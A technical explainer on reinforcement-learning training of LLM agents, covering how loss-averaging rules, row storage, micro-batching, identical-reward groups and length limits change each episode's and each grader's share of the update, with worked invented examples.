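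Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, identify the same problem in training search agents and solve it the other way. They leave summary tokens out of the loss and multiply the advantage of each remaining segment by its share of the episode's generated tokens. If segment $k$ has $L_{i,k}$ of the episode's $L_i$ tokens, each of its tokens gets the coefficient

$$\frac{1}{L_{i,k}} \cdot \frac{L_{i,k}}{L_i} = \frac{1}{L_i}$$

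before the average over episodes. This restores episode-mean exactly. An episode of 40,000 tokens weighs the same whether it fills one row or is cut into pieces of 30,000 and 10,000. Clipping still depends on where the cuts fall, because Pang and colleagues compute one importance ratio per segment.

The number of summaries doesn't affect an episode's weight in either method. Length does in the method of Li and colleagues, where an episode with four times as many generated tokens has four times the weight, but not in that of Pang and colleagues.

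The same generated token can also appear in several rows. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build websites, stores conversation histories as a tree and turns paths through the tree into rows. An "ownership mask" ensures that a repeated token enters the loss at most once, and each episode contributes one terminal reward to the group's statistics. The system keeps the first and last rows of an episode and a limited number of others, so some of a very long episode's tokens may never enter the loss.

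*CUA-Gym* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, cuts a long episode into several overlapping views and gives each the full reward, without splitting or discounting it. It describes the identical rewards as more views of the same advantage signal. If the loss then averages over rows, an episode with more views also gets more weight.

### One success, one failure and two errors

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of one row per turn in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. In one example, the same version of a model attempted a task twice. It succeeded once after 14 turns and 1,663 generated tokens, and failed once after 50 turns, the maximum, and 6,446 tokens. The failure therefore supplies 78.1% of the pair's rows and 79.5% of its tokens.

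This imbalance can affect both the advantage and the loss in a training step. The advantage is affected if the code attaches the episode's reward to every row and then averages over rows. The mean reward of the pair is then 14/64, or 0.22, although half of the attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome-statistics multiplicity. In the loss, the failure has 79.5% of the weight under token-mean, or 78.1% under row-mean, which they call objective-mass imbalance.

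*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the error in the mean for any group with rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $q$ of the episodes succeeded, and failures have on average $\Delta$ times as many turns as successes, then

$$\mu_{\text{episode}} - \mu_{\text{turn}} = \frac{q(1-q)(\Delta - 1)}{q + (1-q)\Delta}$$

For the ALFWorld pair, $q$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 3.57, which gives 0.28, the difference between 0.5 and 0.22. A more general identity expresses this gap as a covariance between length and reward. When failures run longer than successes, counting turns makes the mean reward too low, so successes appear too far above the mean and failures too close to it.

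Zhang and colleagues propose a separate fix for each error. Outcome Alignment computes the group's mean and standard deviation with one entry per episode, then copies each episode's advantage to its rows. Mass Alignment adds up an episode's token losses across all its rows, divides by the episode's token count, and averages over episodes. Mass Alignment is therefore the episode-mean rule applied to whole episodes rather than individual rows.

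The fixes interact, as the table below shows for the pair. Each advantage is the reward minus the mean reward, not divided by the standard deviation. The last column sums each episode's weight times its advantage.

| Version | Advantage of the success | Advantage of the failure | Weight of the success | Weight of the failure | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fix | +0.78 | −0.22 | 20.5% | 79.5% | −0.01 |
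| Outcome Alignment only | +0.50 | −0.50 | 20.5% | 79.5% | −0.29 |
| Mass Alignment only | +0.78 | −0.22 | 50% | 50% | +0.28 |
| Both fixes | +0.50 | −0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With neither fix, the errors nearly cancel, because the failure has about four times the weight but an advantage only about a quarter as large. Correcting only the advantages produces an update that mostly suppresses the failure, while correcting only the weights produces one that mostly reinforces the success. The policy loss that Zhang and colleagues logged during training has the same pattern of signs. Near the start of an update, this loss is roughly the negative of the weighted sum of advantages. On average, it was slightly positive with neither fix, positive with Outcome Alignment, negative with Mass Alignment and close to zero with both. They caution that zero isn't a target for training and that a lower loss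 doesn't mean a better model.

### The results on ALFWorld and WebShop

The experiments used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Runs lasted 150 updates, each using sixteen tasks with eight attempts per task. The baseline computed advantages over rows and averaged the loss over tokens. The table gives success on ALFWorld at the end of training and, in brackets, the average success over the whole run, which is higher when a model learns faster.

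| Version | 1.5B, one seed | 3B, one seed | 3B, mean of two further seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.4% (43.5%) | 74.2% (55.5%) | 70.3% (50.6%) |
| Outcome Alignment only | 38.3% (22.3%) | 61.7% (44.8%) | 66.8% (44.8%) |
| Mass Alignment only | 76.6% (51.0%) | 77.3% (60.1%) | 81.6% (58.3%) |
| Both fixes | 82.8% (46.5%) | 81.2% (58.2%) | 86.3% (59.6%) |

Both fixes together gave the best final result in every column, although in the single-seed runs Mass Alignment alone led for the first 110 updates and fell behind in the last 40. The single-seed gains over the baseline were 9.4 and 7.0 points, or twelve and nine more tasks solved in a validation batch of 128. Those gains would be weak evidence on their own, but two further seeds also improved, by an average of 16 points.

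Outcome Alignment alone did worse than the baseline in both single-seed runs. In two further runs, it learned more slowly both times, ending below the baseline once and level with it once. This matters beyond the paper because most code that stores each episode as one row computes Outcome Alignment with token-mean, so its advantages are correct but its loss weights episodes by length. The bottom row of the table differs from the Outcome Alignment row only in using episode-mean instead of token-mean. On ALFWorld, episode-mean ended about 20 points higher at 3B and 44 points higher at 1.5B.

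Results were mixed on WebShop, where an agent looks for and buys a product that matches a description. Episodes there have at most 15 turns, and failed episodes are not reliably longer than successful ones.

| Version | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 3B | WebShop-SOL, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.6% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Outcome Alignment only | 58.6% | not run | 62.5% |
| Mass Alignment only | 52.3% | not run | 66.4% |
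| Both fixes | 70.3% | 57.0% | 73.4% |

The two fixes together raised final success at 1.5B but lowered it at 3B. In two further seeds at 1.5B, success rose from 47.3% to 58.2% on average, while the average over the run fell slightly, from 30.3% to 29.2%. The baseline itself had reached 65.6% in the original run, so it varied more between experiments than the method improved it. (The later runs also evaluated the model with a different sampling temperature.)

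In WebShop-SOL, a variant of WebShop, an episode ends early only if the agent succeeds, and success earns a reward of 10 while failures earn much less. The two corrections together raised final success on this variant by 8.6 points. Zhang and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the corrections matter most when episode length and outcome are correlated. They acknowledge that the comparison with ordinary WebShop doesn't isolate the cause, because the rewards and the stopping rule both changed and some runs used models of different sizes.

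The corrections also helped two other algorithms on ALFWorld with a 3B model. In comparisons using one seed each, the final success rate rose from 65.6% to 70.3% with GSPO and from 88.3% to 89.8% with GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps.

### What the corrections do to a gradient

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the weighting from everything else that changes during training by using fixed batches of eight attempts at one task and never updating the model. They computed each attempt's gradient once, with respect to all of the model's parameters, and then combined the eight gradients using each version's coefficients.

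The table shows five of the seven batches. Gradient lengths are relative to the baseline. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and negative when they partly oppose each other.

| Environment | Tokens per failure ÷ tokens per success | Length, Outcome Alignment | Length, Mass Alignment | Length, both | Cosine between the two single fixes | Cosine between baseline and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
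| WebShop | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ALFWorld | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 0.261 | 0.998 |
| ALFWorld | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.72 | 1.30 | −0.421 | 0.947 |
| ALFWorld | 3.59 | 2.41 | 3.46 | 1.31 | −0.506 | 0.985 |
| ALFWorld | 8.78 | 2.44 | 5.05 | 1.60 | −0.368 | 0.982 |

In the WebShop batch, where successes and failures had nearly equal lengths, the choice hardly mattered. In the ALFWorld batches, where failures were much longer, each fix applied alone made the gradient's norm two to five times as large, and the two fixes changed the gradient in partly opposite directions. The calculation for the 14-turn and 50-turn pair would suggest this result.

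The last column is harder to reconcile with the training results. With both fixes, the gradient's direction stayed within about 22 degrees of the baseline's in all seven batches, yet the trained models ended up 7 to 16 points apart. Small differences in direction may add up over 150 updates. The fixes also lengthen the gradient more for some groups than for others, which changes how much one task's group counts relative to another's. Because the audit covered one group at a time, its results can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

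The study is small, covering two environments and two model sizes from one family, with one seed for most comparisons, two more for some, and no significance tests. Zhang and colleagues excluded runs affected by bugs, additional ALFWorld runs at 1.5B, and all runs at 7B. The versions are compared after the same number of updates, but they don't use the same amount of computation because their episode lengths differ. The failed attempt in their example averages about 130 generated tokens per turn, and the agent sees only its last two turns of history, so these episodes are very different from the software tasks that make up much of current agent training.

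### Denominators per micro-batch or per device

A batch of long episodes rarely fits in memory, so the code processes a few rows at a time in micro-batches, adds up the gradients, and updates the model's weights after the full batch. It usually also splits the rows among several devices. If the code divides each micro-batch's loss by that micro-batch's own token count, the result is no longer the token mean over the full batch.

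NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* uses a batch of 16 unmasked tokens to show how averaging by micro-batch changes each token's weight. Token-mean gives every token a coefficient of 1/16. If 10 of the tokens are in one micro-batch and 6 in another, and the loss is averaged within each micro-batch and then across the two, the 10 tokens get a coefficient of 1/20 each and the 6 tokens get 1/12. Each micro-batch then has 50% of the weight, whereas token-mean would give them 62.5% and 37.5%.

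With $B$ micro-batches and $T_b$ tokens in micro-batch $b$, each token in that micro-batch has coefficient $1/(B\,T_b)$. Long agent episodes may require a developer to use one row per micro-batch, and the formula is then the same as for `seq-mean-token-mean`. The run therefore uses episode-mean even though the configuration file is set to token-mean. If each turn has its own row, the run uses row-mean instead.

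With larger micro-batches, a row's weight depends on which other rows share its micro-batch. Suppose the sixteen-episode batch is stored as one row per episode and processed two rows at a time. The 100,000-token attempt has 10.4% of the weight if it is paired with a 20,000-token attempt, and 12.3% if it is paired with a math answer. That math answer has 0.25%, while a math answer paired with another math answer has 6.25%. Under true token-mean, the long attempt would have 39.1% and every math answer 0.8%. The same arithmetic applies when each device divides by its own token count and the code then averages over devices, so moving a run to different hardware can change its loss weights even if its settings stay the same.

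In NVIDIA's library, every loss function is marked as token-level or sequence-level. The code counts the valid tokens or sequences in the whole batch, divides each micro-batch's loss by that total, and sums the results. This keeps a sequence-level loss from depending on the hardware, but the loss still depends on how episodes are stored, because an episode stored as fifty rows counts as fifty sequences.

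Mass Alignment must also handle episodes whose rows are split across micro-batches. Zhang and colleagues do this by crediting each micro-batch with the fraction of the episode's tokens it contains. They guarantee equal weights only when the code reduces the loss over a complete group together.

verl now handles this in its aggregation function, whose stated purpose is to make the loss independent of how the program divides the work. If the caller doesn't supply the whole batch's token count for token-mean, the function stops with an error when several devices share the batch, and falls back on a local count when there is only one. The file also retains an older loss function, marked as deprecated, which calls the aggregation function without any global count and so divides by the tokens in whatever rows it receives. Its replacement passes the global counts. Two verl runs with the same `token-mean`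 setting may therefore have weighted long episodes differently, depending on the version of the library and the size of the micro-batches.

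## Why do token counts and episode counts give different grader shares?

If answer checkers score most of a run's episodes but those episodes are short, their share is large by episode count and small by token count. Both shares are correct, and a short formula converts one into the other.

### The conversion

Assume for now that every episode has exactly one grader. Grader $k$ scores $N_k$ of the run's $N$ episodes. These episodes come from $P_k$ of the run's $P$ prompts, contain $T_k$ of its $T$ generated tokens and fill $M_k$ of its $M$ rows. The grader's share is $N_k/N$ by episodes, $P_k/P$ by prompts, $T_k/T$ by generated tokens and $M_k/M$ by rows.

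Let $\bar n_k$ be the mean number of generated tokens in grader $k$'s episodes, and $\bar n$ the mean over all episodes. Then $T_k = N_k\,\bar n_k$ and $T = N\,\bar n$, so

$$\frac{T_k}{T} = \frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{\bar n_k}{\bar n}, \qquad \bar n = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\bar n_j$$

A grader's token share equals its episode share times its mean episode length, divided by the mean length of all episodes. If a grader's episodes average five times the overall mean length, its token share is five times its episode share. The overall mean is the average of the graders' mean lengths, weighted by their episode shares, so you can do the conversion from each grader's episode share and mean length without knowing the size of the run.

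The formula is an example of the size-biased sampling that Fan and colleagues describe. They write the average of any quantity $f$ under token-mean as $\sum_i n_i f_i / \sum_i n_i$. If $f_i$ is 1 for grader $k$'s episodes and 0 for all others, this average is $T_k/T$.

To go from tokens back to episodes, divide each token share by the grader's mean length and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

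$$\frac{N_k}{N} = \frac{(T_k/T)\,/\,\bar n_k}{\sum_j (T_j/T)\,/\,\bar n_j}$$

The formula requires mean episode lengths because a few very long episodes can double the number of tokens without changing the median, and a length limit gives only an upper bound on the mean. The same formula works for rows, with mean rows per episode in place of mean length, and for any other quantity that adds up over episodes.

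### A thousand episodes with four graders

The following run is invented. It has 1,000 episodes of four kinds, each with its own grader.

| Task | Grader | Episodes | Generated tokens per episode | Turns | Tool tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math answer | answer checker | 600 | 4,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Code repair | test suite | 100 | 60,000 | 50 | 140,000 |
| Research task | judging model | 100 | 30,000 | 30 | 120,000 |
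| Chat | reward model | 200 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

The model writes 11.6 million tokens in total, an average of 11,600 per episode. A math answer is 0.34 times the average length, so the answer checker accounts for 60% of episodes but 21% of tokens. A code repair is 5.2 times the average length, so the test suite accounts for 10% of episodes but 52% of tokens. The table gives the shares for four ways of counting, rounded to whole percentages.

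| Grader | Episodes | Generated tokens | Rows, one per turn | All tokens, tool output included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 60% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| Test suite | 10% | 52% | 57% | 53% |
| Judging model | 10% | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Reward model | 20% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

A developer could truthfully describe this run as either mostly math with an answer checker or mostly software engineering with a test suite.

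Agent tasks make up an even larger share of the run when counted by rows than by tokens, because their turns are short. A repair has 1,200 generated tokens per turn and a research task has 1,000, while a math answer has 4,000 in a single turn. Row shares are also sensitive to the number of turns. At 30 turns per repair, the low end of the range that *ROLLART* gives for software tasks, the test suite and the judging model would each have 44% of the rows.

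Because the shares must add up to 100%, a change in one kind of episode changes every grader's share. If repairs grew from 60,000 to 90,000 tokens during training, the test suite's token share would rise to 62% and the answer checker's would fall from 21% to 16%, even though the math answers had not changed.

### Which tokens belong in the count

Two developers who both count tokens can still disagree if only one of them includes the tokens the model didn't write. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of why agents' benchmark results vary between runs, follows common usage in defining a trajectory as the whole conversation in order, including the environment's tokens as well as the model's. By that definition, a repair in the example is at least 200,000 tokens long, of which the model wrote 60,000. The gap is likely to be large in practice too. *In-Model Context Compression with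 Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in agent trajectories from real use, tool observations took up the largest part of the accumulated context and kept growing as the agent worked.

A developer can also count too few tokens by leaving out the agent's tool calls, which the model generates. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found that tool calls accounted for 88% to 98% of the output of one model that doesn't reason before acting, and for about half or more of the output of a reasoning model in four of five workloads. Suppose 80% of the generated tokens in the repairs and research tasks are tool calls. A developer who counted only reasoning and messages would calculate the test suite's share as 27% instead of 52%, and the answer checker's as 55% instead of 21%.

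A system that stores one row per turn may process the earlier conversation again in every row. If all the turns of a repair are alike, its 50 rows contain about 5 million tokens. With these repeated tokens included, the test suite grades 69% of the run's tokens and the answer checker 0.3%. These shares give some indication of how much computation each grader's episodes require (less if the software reuses its earlier work), but the repeated tokens have no weight in the loss.

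### Which count matches the loss weight

*ARLArena* describes the averaging rules as different estimators of an average over trajectories and tokens. Under each rule, one count directly gives a grader's share of the loss weight. These are the shares in the invented run, assuming every batch has the same mixture.

| Rule | Matching count | Answer checker | Test suite | Judging model | Reward model |
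|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | generated tokens | 21% | 52% | 26% | 2% |
| Fixed-constant sum | generated tokens | 21% | 52% | 26% | 2% |
| Episode-mean | episodes | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| `seq-mean-token-mean` with one row per turn | rows | 7% | 57% | 34% | 2% |
| Prompt-mean | prompts | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

No averaging rule gives grader shares that match the count of all tokens, because tool output doesn't enter the loss. If the mixture varies between batches, each rule's matching count gives the shares only within a batch. Under token-mean, a grader's share for the whole run is then the average of its token shares in each batch, which can differ from its share of the tokens pooled across the run.

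The shares under prompt-mean equal the episode shares only because every prompt in the example has the same number of attempts. With ten attempts per prompt, the run has 60 math problems, 10 bugs, 10 research questions and 20 chat prompts. Agent episodes take a lot of compute, so a developer might instead use 20 bugs with five attempts each. The test suite would still score 100 of the 1,000 episodes, but its bugs would be 20 of 110 prompts. Its share of the loss would be 18% under prompt-mean and 10% under episode-mean.

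Within a group of attempts at the same bug, prompt-mean still weights each attempt by its length. This doesn't change the grader share, since the test suite scores every attempt in the group, but one very long attempt can provide much of the training signal for that bug.

Under other rules, equal numbers of groups can have unequal weight in the loss. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phones and desktop computers. Each update used 64 groups of eight attempts, with 32 groups reserved for each domain. Their loss adds up the token losses and divides the sum by one number for all episodes, so a domain's weight within an update is proportional to the number of tokens generated in it. If a desktop attempt had twice as many generated tokens as a phone attempt, desktop tasks would have two thirds of the weight. The grader's share would still be 100% by any count,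 because one vision-language model judges both domains.

### Groups in which all attempts get the same reward

All the counts so far include groups with identical rewards. Every advantage in these groups is zero, so the grader's rewards there have no effect on training. A grader share meant to describe training should exclude them.

Let $s_k$ be grader $k$'s episode share and $r_k$ the fraction of its episodes that belong to groups with some difference in reward. The corrected share is

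$$s'_k = \frac{s_k\,r_k}{\sum_j s_j\,r_j}$$

Suppose 60% of the math episodes drop out because the model always solves those problems or always fails them, and all other groups remain. Then 240 of the 640 remaining episodes are math, so the answer checker's share of episodes falls from 60% to 37.5%. Its share of generated tokens falls from 21% to 9%, while the test suite's share of tokens rises to 59%.

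This token figure assumes that discarding problems didn't change the average length of the math answers. If the discarded problems were mostly easy ones with short answers, and the remaining answers averaged 6,000 tokens, the answer checker's share of tokens would be 14%.

Agent tasks can lose share in the same way. If 60% of the repairs had dropped out and all the math had stayed, the test suite and the answer checker would each have 30% of the generated tokens.

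The number of groups that drop out depends on task difficulty and group size. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem the model solves 90% of the time, that probability is 43% with eight attempts and 19% with sixteen. For a problem it solves half the time, the probability is under 1% with eight attempts. Selecting tasks with a success rate near 50%, as *MintAct* did, keeps most groups useful.

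The share of groups with identical rewards varies too widely for one standard correction factor. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and found that these groups made up between 10% and 90% of an iteration, with a mean of 42%. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a very large model, about 5% of groups still had identical rewards after steps such as sampling more attempts per prompt.

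Ties are common when a grader gives only 0 or 1, as answer checkers and test suites often do. A learned reward model gives scores with many decimals, so two chats almost never tie. The correction therefore tends to shift share from checkers and tests to reward models, even if the differences between the chats are tiny. GRPO enlarges these differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

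*DAPO* replaces the groups that give no gradient, while other recipes only remove them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared removing these groups with leaving them in the loss calculation and found that removing them gave a higher performance ceiling. Within one batch, removing them increases the total weight of the remaining episodes without changing how that weight is shared among them. Under episode-mean, if the 360 math episodes without a gradient stay in the denominator, the other 640 episodes have 64% of the weight they would have if the 360 were removed.

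Useless groups can also change the advantages in other groups. Some recipes divide all advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch, and the zeros from useless groups shrink it. If 36% of the episodes have an advantage of zero, the standard deviation over episodes is 0.8 times what it would be without them, so every other advantage becomes 1.25 times as large. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model. Normalizing without the zeros worked best, not normalizing came second, and normalizing with the zeros worked worst. The paper attributes the harm to batches with few useful groups, where the advantages are enlarged most and the gradient comes from the fewest episodes.

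A group with identical rewards may still change the model if the loss has other terms, such as a KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the update. That part of the update doesn't come from the grader, so it doesn't belong in the grader's share.

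### Planned shares and realized shares

The mixture of domains that a developer configures can differ from the one that reaches the optimizer, because some domains finish their episodes sooner and some lose more groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. In *MintAct*, the time an attempt takes differs by an order of magnitude between domains. If the mixture isn't controlled, a domain's contribution there is the rate at which it finishes groups times the fraction of those groups with mixed outcomes.

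In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five domains, with planned shares of 40% math, 25% code, 15% logic puzzles, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling. Each domain had its own automatic grader, such as exact matching for math answers and test cases for code. Of the first 2,928 completed episodes, 20.5% were function calling instead of the planned 10%, and 5.7% were logic puzzles instead of 15%.

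Their sampler then corrected the drift by choosing more prompts from domains that had fallen below their targets. After 683,000 episodes, every domain's share of completed episodes was within 0.05 percentage points of its target. The program counted these episodes before discarding groups with identical rewards, and Pardinas and colleagues note that the sampler doesn't guarantee the mixture after that step. They used GSPO, which gives episodes equal weight before clipping, so their loss depends on the mixture of episodes that remains.

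In *MintAct*, the quota applies later. The trainer first discards groups whose rewards are all identical, then admits the rest until each domain has filled its quota. This controls the mixture of groups in the loss unless a domain produces no useful groups for too long. The trainer then lifts the quotas and fills the batch from the other domain, since it would otherwise wait forever.

Pretraining has a similar problem. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) mixed mathematics with another kind of text and then masked some tokens out of the loss.

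| Planned share of math, by sampled tokens | Share of math among tokens in the loss |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 9.9% |
| 25% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 43.6% |

In all three mixtures, the ratio of math to other text in the loss is about 0.77 times the planned ratio. One survival rate therefore explains the whole table and is enough to predict the realized share of any similar mixture. The corrected grader share has the same form, with $r_k$ as the survival rate, but $r_k$ changes as the model learns to solve more of its problems.

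### Episodes with more than one grader

Many episodes get a reward from several sources. A test suite may decide whether a patch works while a judging model scores its style, and a length penalty acts as a further grader. The total reward is often a weighted sum, and for two graders the advantage then splits exactly:

$$R_i = a\,R^{(1)}_i + b\,R^{(2)}_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_i = a\left(R^{(1)}_i - \bar R^{(1)}\right) + b\left(R^{(2)}_i - \bar R^{(2)}\right)$$

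Here $\bar R^{(1)}$ and $\bar R^{(2)}$ are the group's means. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, it divides both parts by the same number. The two parts add up to the advantage, but they can have opposite signs, and the equation doesn't determine what percentage of the episode belongs to each grader.

In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts to fix one bug. The test suite scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The judging model scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and its score counts half as much as the test result. With each grader's mean subtracted, the test suite contributes +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 to the advantages, and the judge contributes −0.15, +0.05, +0.15 and −0.05. There are at least five possible conventions for calculating each grader's share.

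| Convention | Test suite | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the whole episode to every grader involved | 100% | 100% |
| Split it equally | 50% | 50% |
| Split it by the coefficients in the reward | 67% | 33% |
| Split it by the average size of each part of the advantage | 83% | 17% |
| Split it by each part's covariance with the total reward | 106% | −6% |

The judge gets a negative share in the last row because it mostly gave higher scores to the patches that failed the tests, which reduced the differences in total reward. Each row measures something useful. Crediting the whole episode to every grader shows how much of the training a faulty judge could have affected, though the shares then add up to more than 100%. The coefficients show the weighting the developer intended. The size of the advantages shows how strongly each grader influenced training in this group, and would differ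 in the next group.

If all four patches had passed the tests, the test suite's share would have been zero and the judge would have supplied the entire advantage. *TRCA* (2026), a method for agents on long tasks, combines the final outcome with rubric-based scores for individual steps. When all outcomes in a group are the same, it sets the outcome's advantage to zero and updates the policy using the step scores alone. A group that would otherwise drop out of the count then stays in, with its whole share credited to the rubric.

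When one grader gates another, their scores aren't added together, so there is no total to divide into shares. *MintAct* kept an episode for supervised training on tool use only if it passed both a judging model and an automatic check of the environment's final state. A reward in reinforcement learning could be computed the same way. If an episode fails both checks, either failure alone would have been enough to reject it, so any division of credit for the rejection is arbitrary.

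Even a single reward can be hard to label as rule-based or learned. To score an outlined object, Fan and colleagues use a separate model, SAM3, to turn the agent's box and points into an outline, which a fixed formula compares with the correct one. One could call this grader rule-based because of the formula or learned because of SAM3. If SAM3 fails to return an outline, the code scores the box instead. The training data records which episodes used this fallback, so at least those can be counted separately.

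The choice of convention can change the totals a lot. Suppose an answer checker also verifies a fact in each of the 100 research tasks of the invented run. Splitting the tokens from those episodes equally between the judging model and the checker raises the checker's token share from 21% to 34%, and crediting the checker with all of them raises it to 47%. A developer can avoid the choice by reporting "judging model and answer checker" as a separate category, which is better if there are only a few combinations.

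### What a developer must disclose

If we know only that test suites scored 10% of the episodes, their share of the tokens could be almost anything. We can calculate that share if we also know the mean episode length for each grader. Other conversions need other figures, which would fit in one table of a technical report.

| To convert episode shares into shares of | A reader needs, for each grader |
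|---|---|
| Generated tokens | mean generated tokens per episode, including tool calls |
| Rows | mean rows per episode, including any rows for summaries |
| All tokens | mean tokens per episode, including tool output, and whether prompts count |
| Prompts | number of attempts per prompt |
| Episodes that produce a gradient | fraction of episodes in groups with different rewards |
| Generated tokens that produce a gradient | that fraction, and the mean length of those episodes |

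To find each grader's share of the loss weight, a reader also needs to know the averaging rule, how episodes fill rows, and whether the denominator covers the whole batch or only part of it. The developer has to say whether episodes were counted before or after groups with identical rewards were discarded, and how episodes with several graders were counted.

One set of figures may not describe a whole run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports adjusting the proportions of its domains at each stage of training and raising the maximum context length domain by domain. Changing the proportions changes the episode shares, and a higher limit can change the mean lengths, so both numbers used in the conversion may differ between stages. Working out a share for the whole run would require the figures for each stage and the number of updates in each.

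## How do length penalties and truncation change the weight of long episodes?

Every training run cuts off episodes that reach a limit, which may be set in tokens, turns, time or context. The developer can score these episodes as failures, leave them out of the loss, or have the model give a final answer from the work it has done so far and grade that. The developer can also discourage long episodes before they reach the limit by subtracting a penalty from their reward.

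An episode affects the update through its loss weight and its advantage, and these devices act on different parts of that product.

| Device | Generated tokens | Loss weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, turn or time limit | fewer | lower under token-mean, unchanged under episode-mean | usually that of a failure |
| Masking of cut-off episodes | unchanged | zero | no effect on this episode, but its reward may still affect the rest of the group |
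| Length penalty | unchanged | unchanged | lower |
| Forced ending | fewer, plus a short answer | follows the length, as with a limit | depends on the grade |

### A limit on length

In the invented run with four graders, 100 of the 1,000 episodes are code repairs of 60,000 tokens each, graded by the test suite. If a limit cuts every repair at 32,000 tokens, the repairs shrink from 6 million tokens to 3.2 million, and the test suite's share of the tokens falls from 52% to 36%. The judging model's share rises from 26% to 34% and the answer checker's from 21% to 27%, although their episodes are unchanged. Under episode-mean, the repairs would keep their 10% of the weight, and each remaining token's coefficient would almost double.

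The repairs carry 36% of the loss weight, but their effect may be much smaller. An agent that is cut off halfway has often not fixed the bug. If every attempt fails the tests for this reason, the rewards within each group are identical and the tests contribute no gradient. If only some attempts finish in time, the tests mostly separate quick attempts from slow ones. Counting attempts that hit a hard limit as failures therefore works as a length penalty, even if the developer never wrote one.

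Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, raised the turn limit during training. Their 9-billion-parameter research agent, which searches the web and inspects images, could take at most 25 tool-using turns in the first five training steps, 50 in the next ten and 75 in the last ten. They argue that early in training, extra turns mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A separate run with a 75-turn limit from the start did about as well in early validation as a run limited to 25, then got worse. But the 25-turn run also got worse as it continued, and both runs kept using guidance from a teacher model, which they turned off after five steps in the main run, so the decline may have come from the teacher rather than the limit.

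*Long-MDR* uses an episode-mean loss, so raising the limit didn't give longer episodes more weight. With a token-mean loss, each increase could have shifted weight towards the longest episodes. The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, so the typical episode ended long before the limit.

### Masking the episodes that were cut off

At first, *DAPO* gave truncated answers a punitive reward. This penalizes sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to the reward and may make it harder for the model to learn which reasoning is valid. Overlong filtering instead masks truncated answers, so they have no weight in the loss. Adding this filtering to plain GRPO made training more stable and raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. That gain is six times the gain from the token-level loss, but *DAPO* added its changes one after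 another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. It masks an entire episode if the agent exceeds the maximum number of turns or the maximum response length, or never gives a final answer. Such episodes had made training unstable and kept the model from learning to use its tools well. Giving them low rewards would also discourage long exploration. Masking adds almost no computation, because the code doesn't generate replacement episodes.

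Suppose the training code masks half the repairs in the four-grader run. The test suite then accounts for 50 of the 950 remaining episodes (5%) and 3 million of the 8.6 million remaining tokens (35%). The token share assumes that the masked repairs are as long as the others, but a length limit masks the longest ones. If half the repairs took 30,000 tokens and half took 90,000, the mean would still be 60,000, but masking the longer half would reduce the test suite's share of tokens to 21%, while its share of episodes would stay at 5%.

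A low token limit combined with a mask on cut-off episodes can keep a grader from affecting the update at all. If every repair needs 60,000 tokens and the limit is 32,000, every repair would be cut off and masked. The test suite would then have no share of the update, although the agent would still generate 3.2 million tokens on repairs.

Some systems drop slow episodes before grading them. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns on one task. Their scheduler starts more attempts than the update needs, keeps the first to finish, and cancels the rest so that a few slow ones don't hold up the step. A cancelled attempt has zero weight in the loss, like a masked one, but it wouldn't appear in a count of completed episodes. In a run that mixes tasks with different graders, a scheduler like this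 would reduce the share of the loss that comes from whichever grader scores the slowest tasks.

### What masking does to the rest of the group

An episode with no weight in the loss can still affect the advantages of the other episodes in its group through its reward. Suppose three of four attempts at a bug pass the tests and the fourth is cut off at the limit. If the code counts the cut-off attempt as a zero in the group's mean, the mean is 0.75 and each success has an advantage of +0.25. All three successes then become more likely, because the loss leaves out the cut-off attempt's advantage of −0.75, which would have balanced them. If the code also leaves the cut-off attempt out of the mean, the three successes have identical rewards and the group contributes no gradient.

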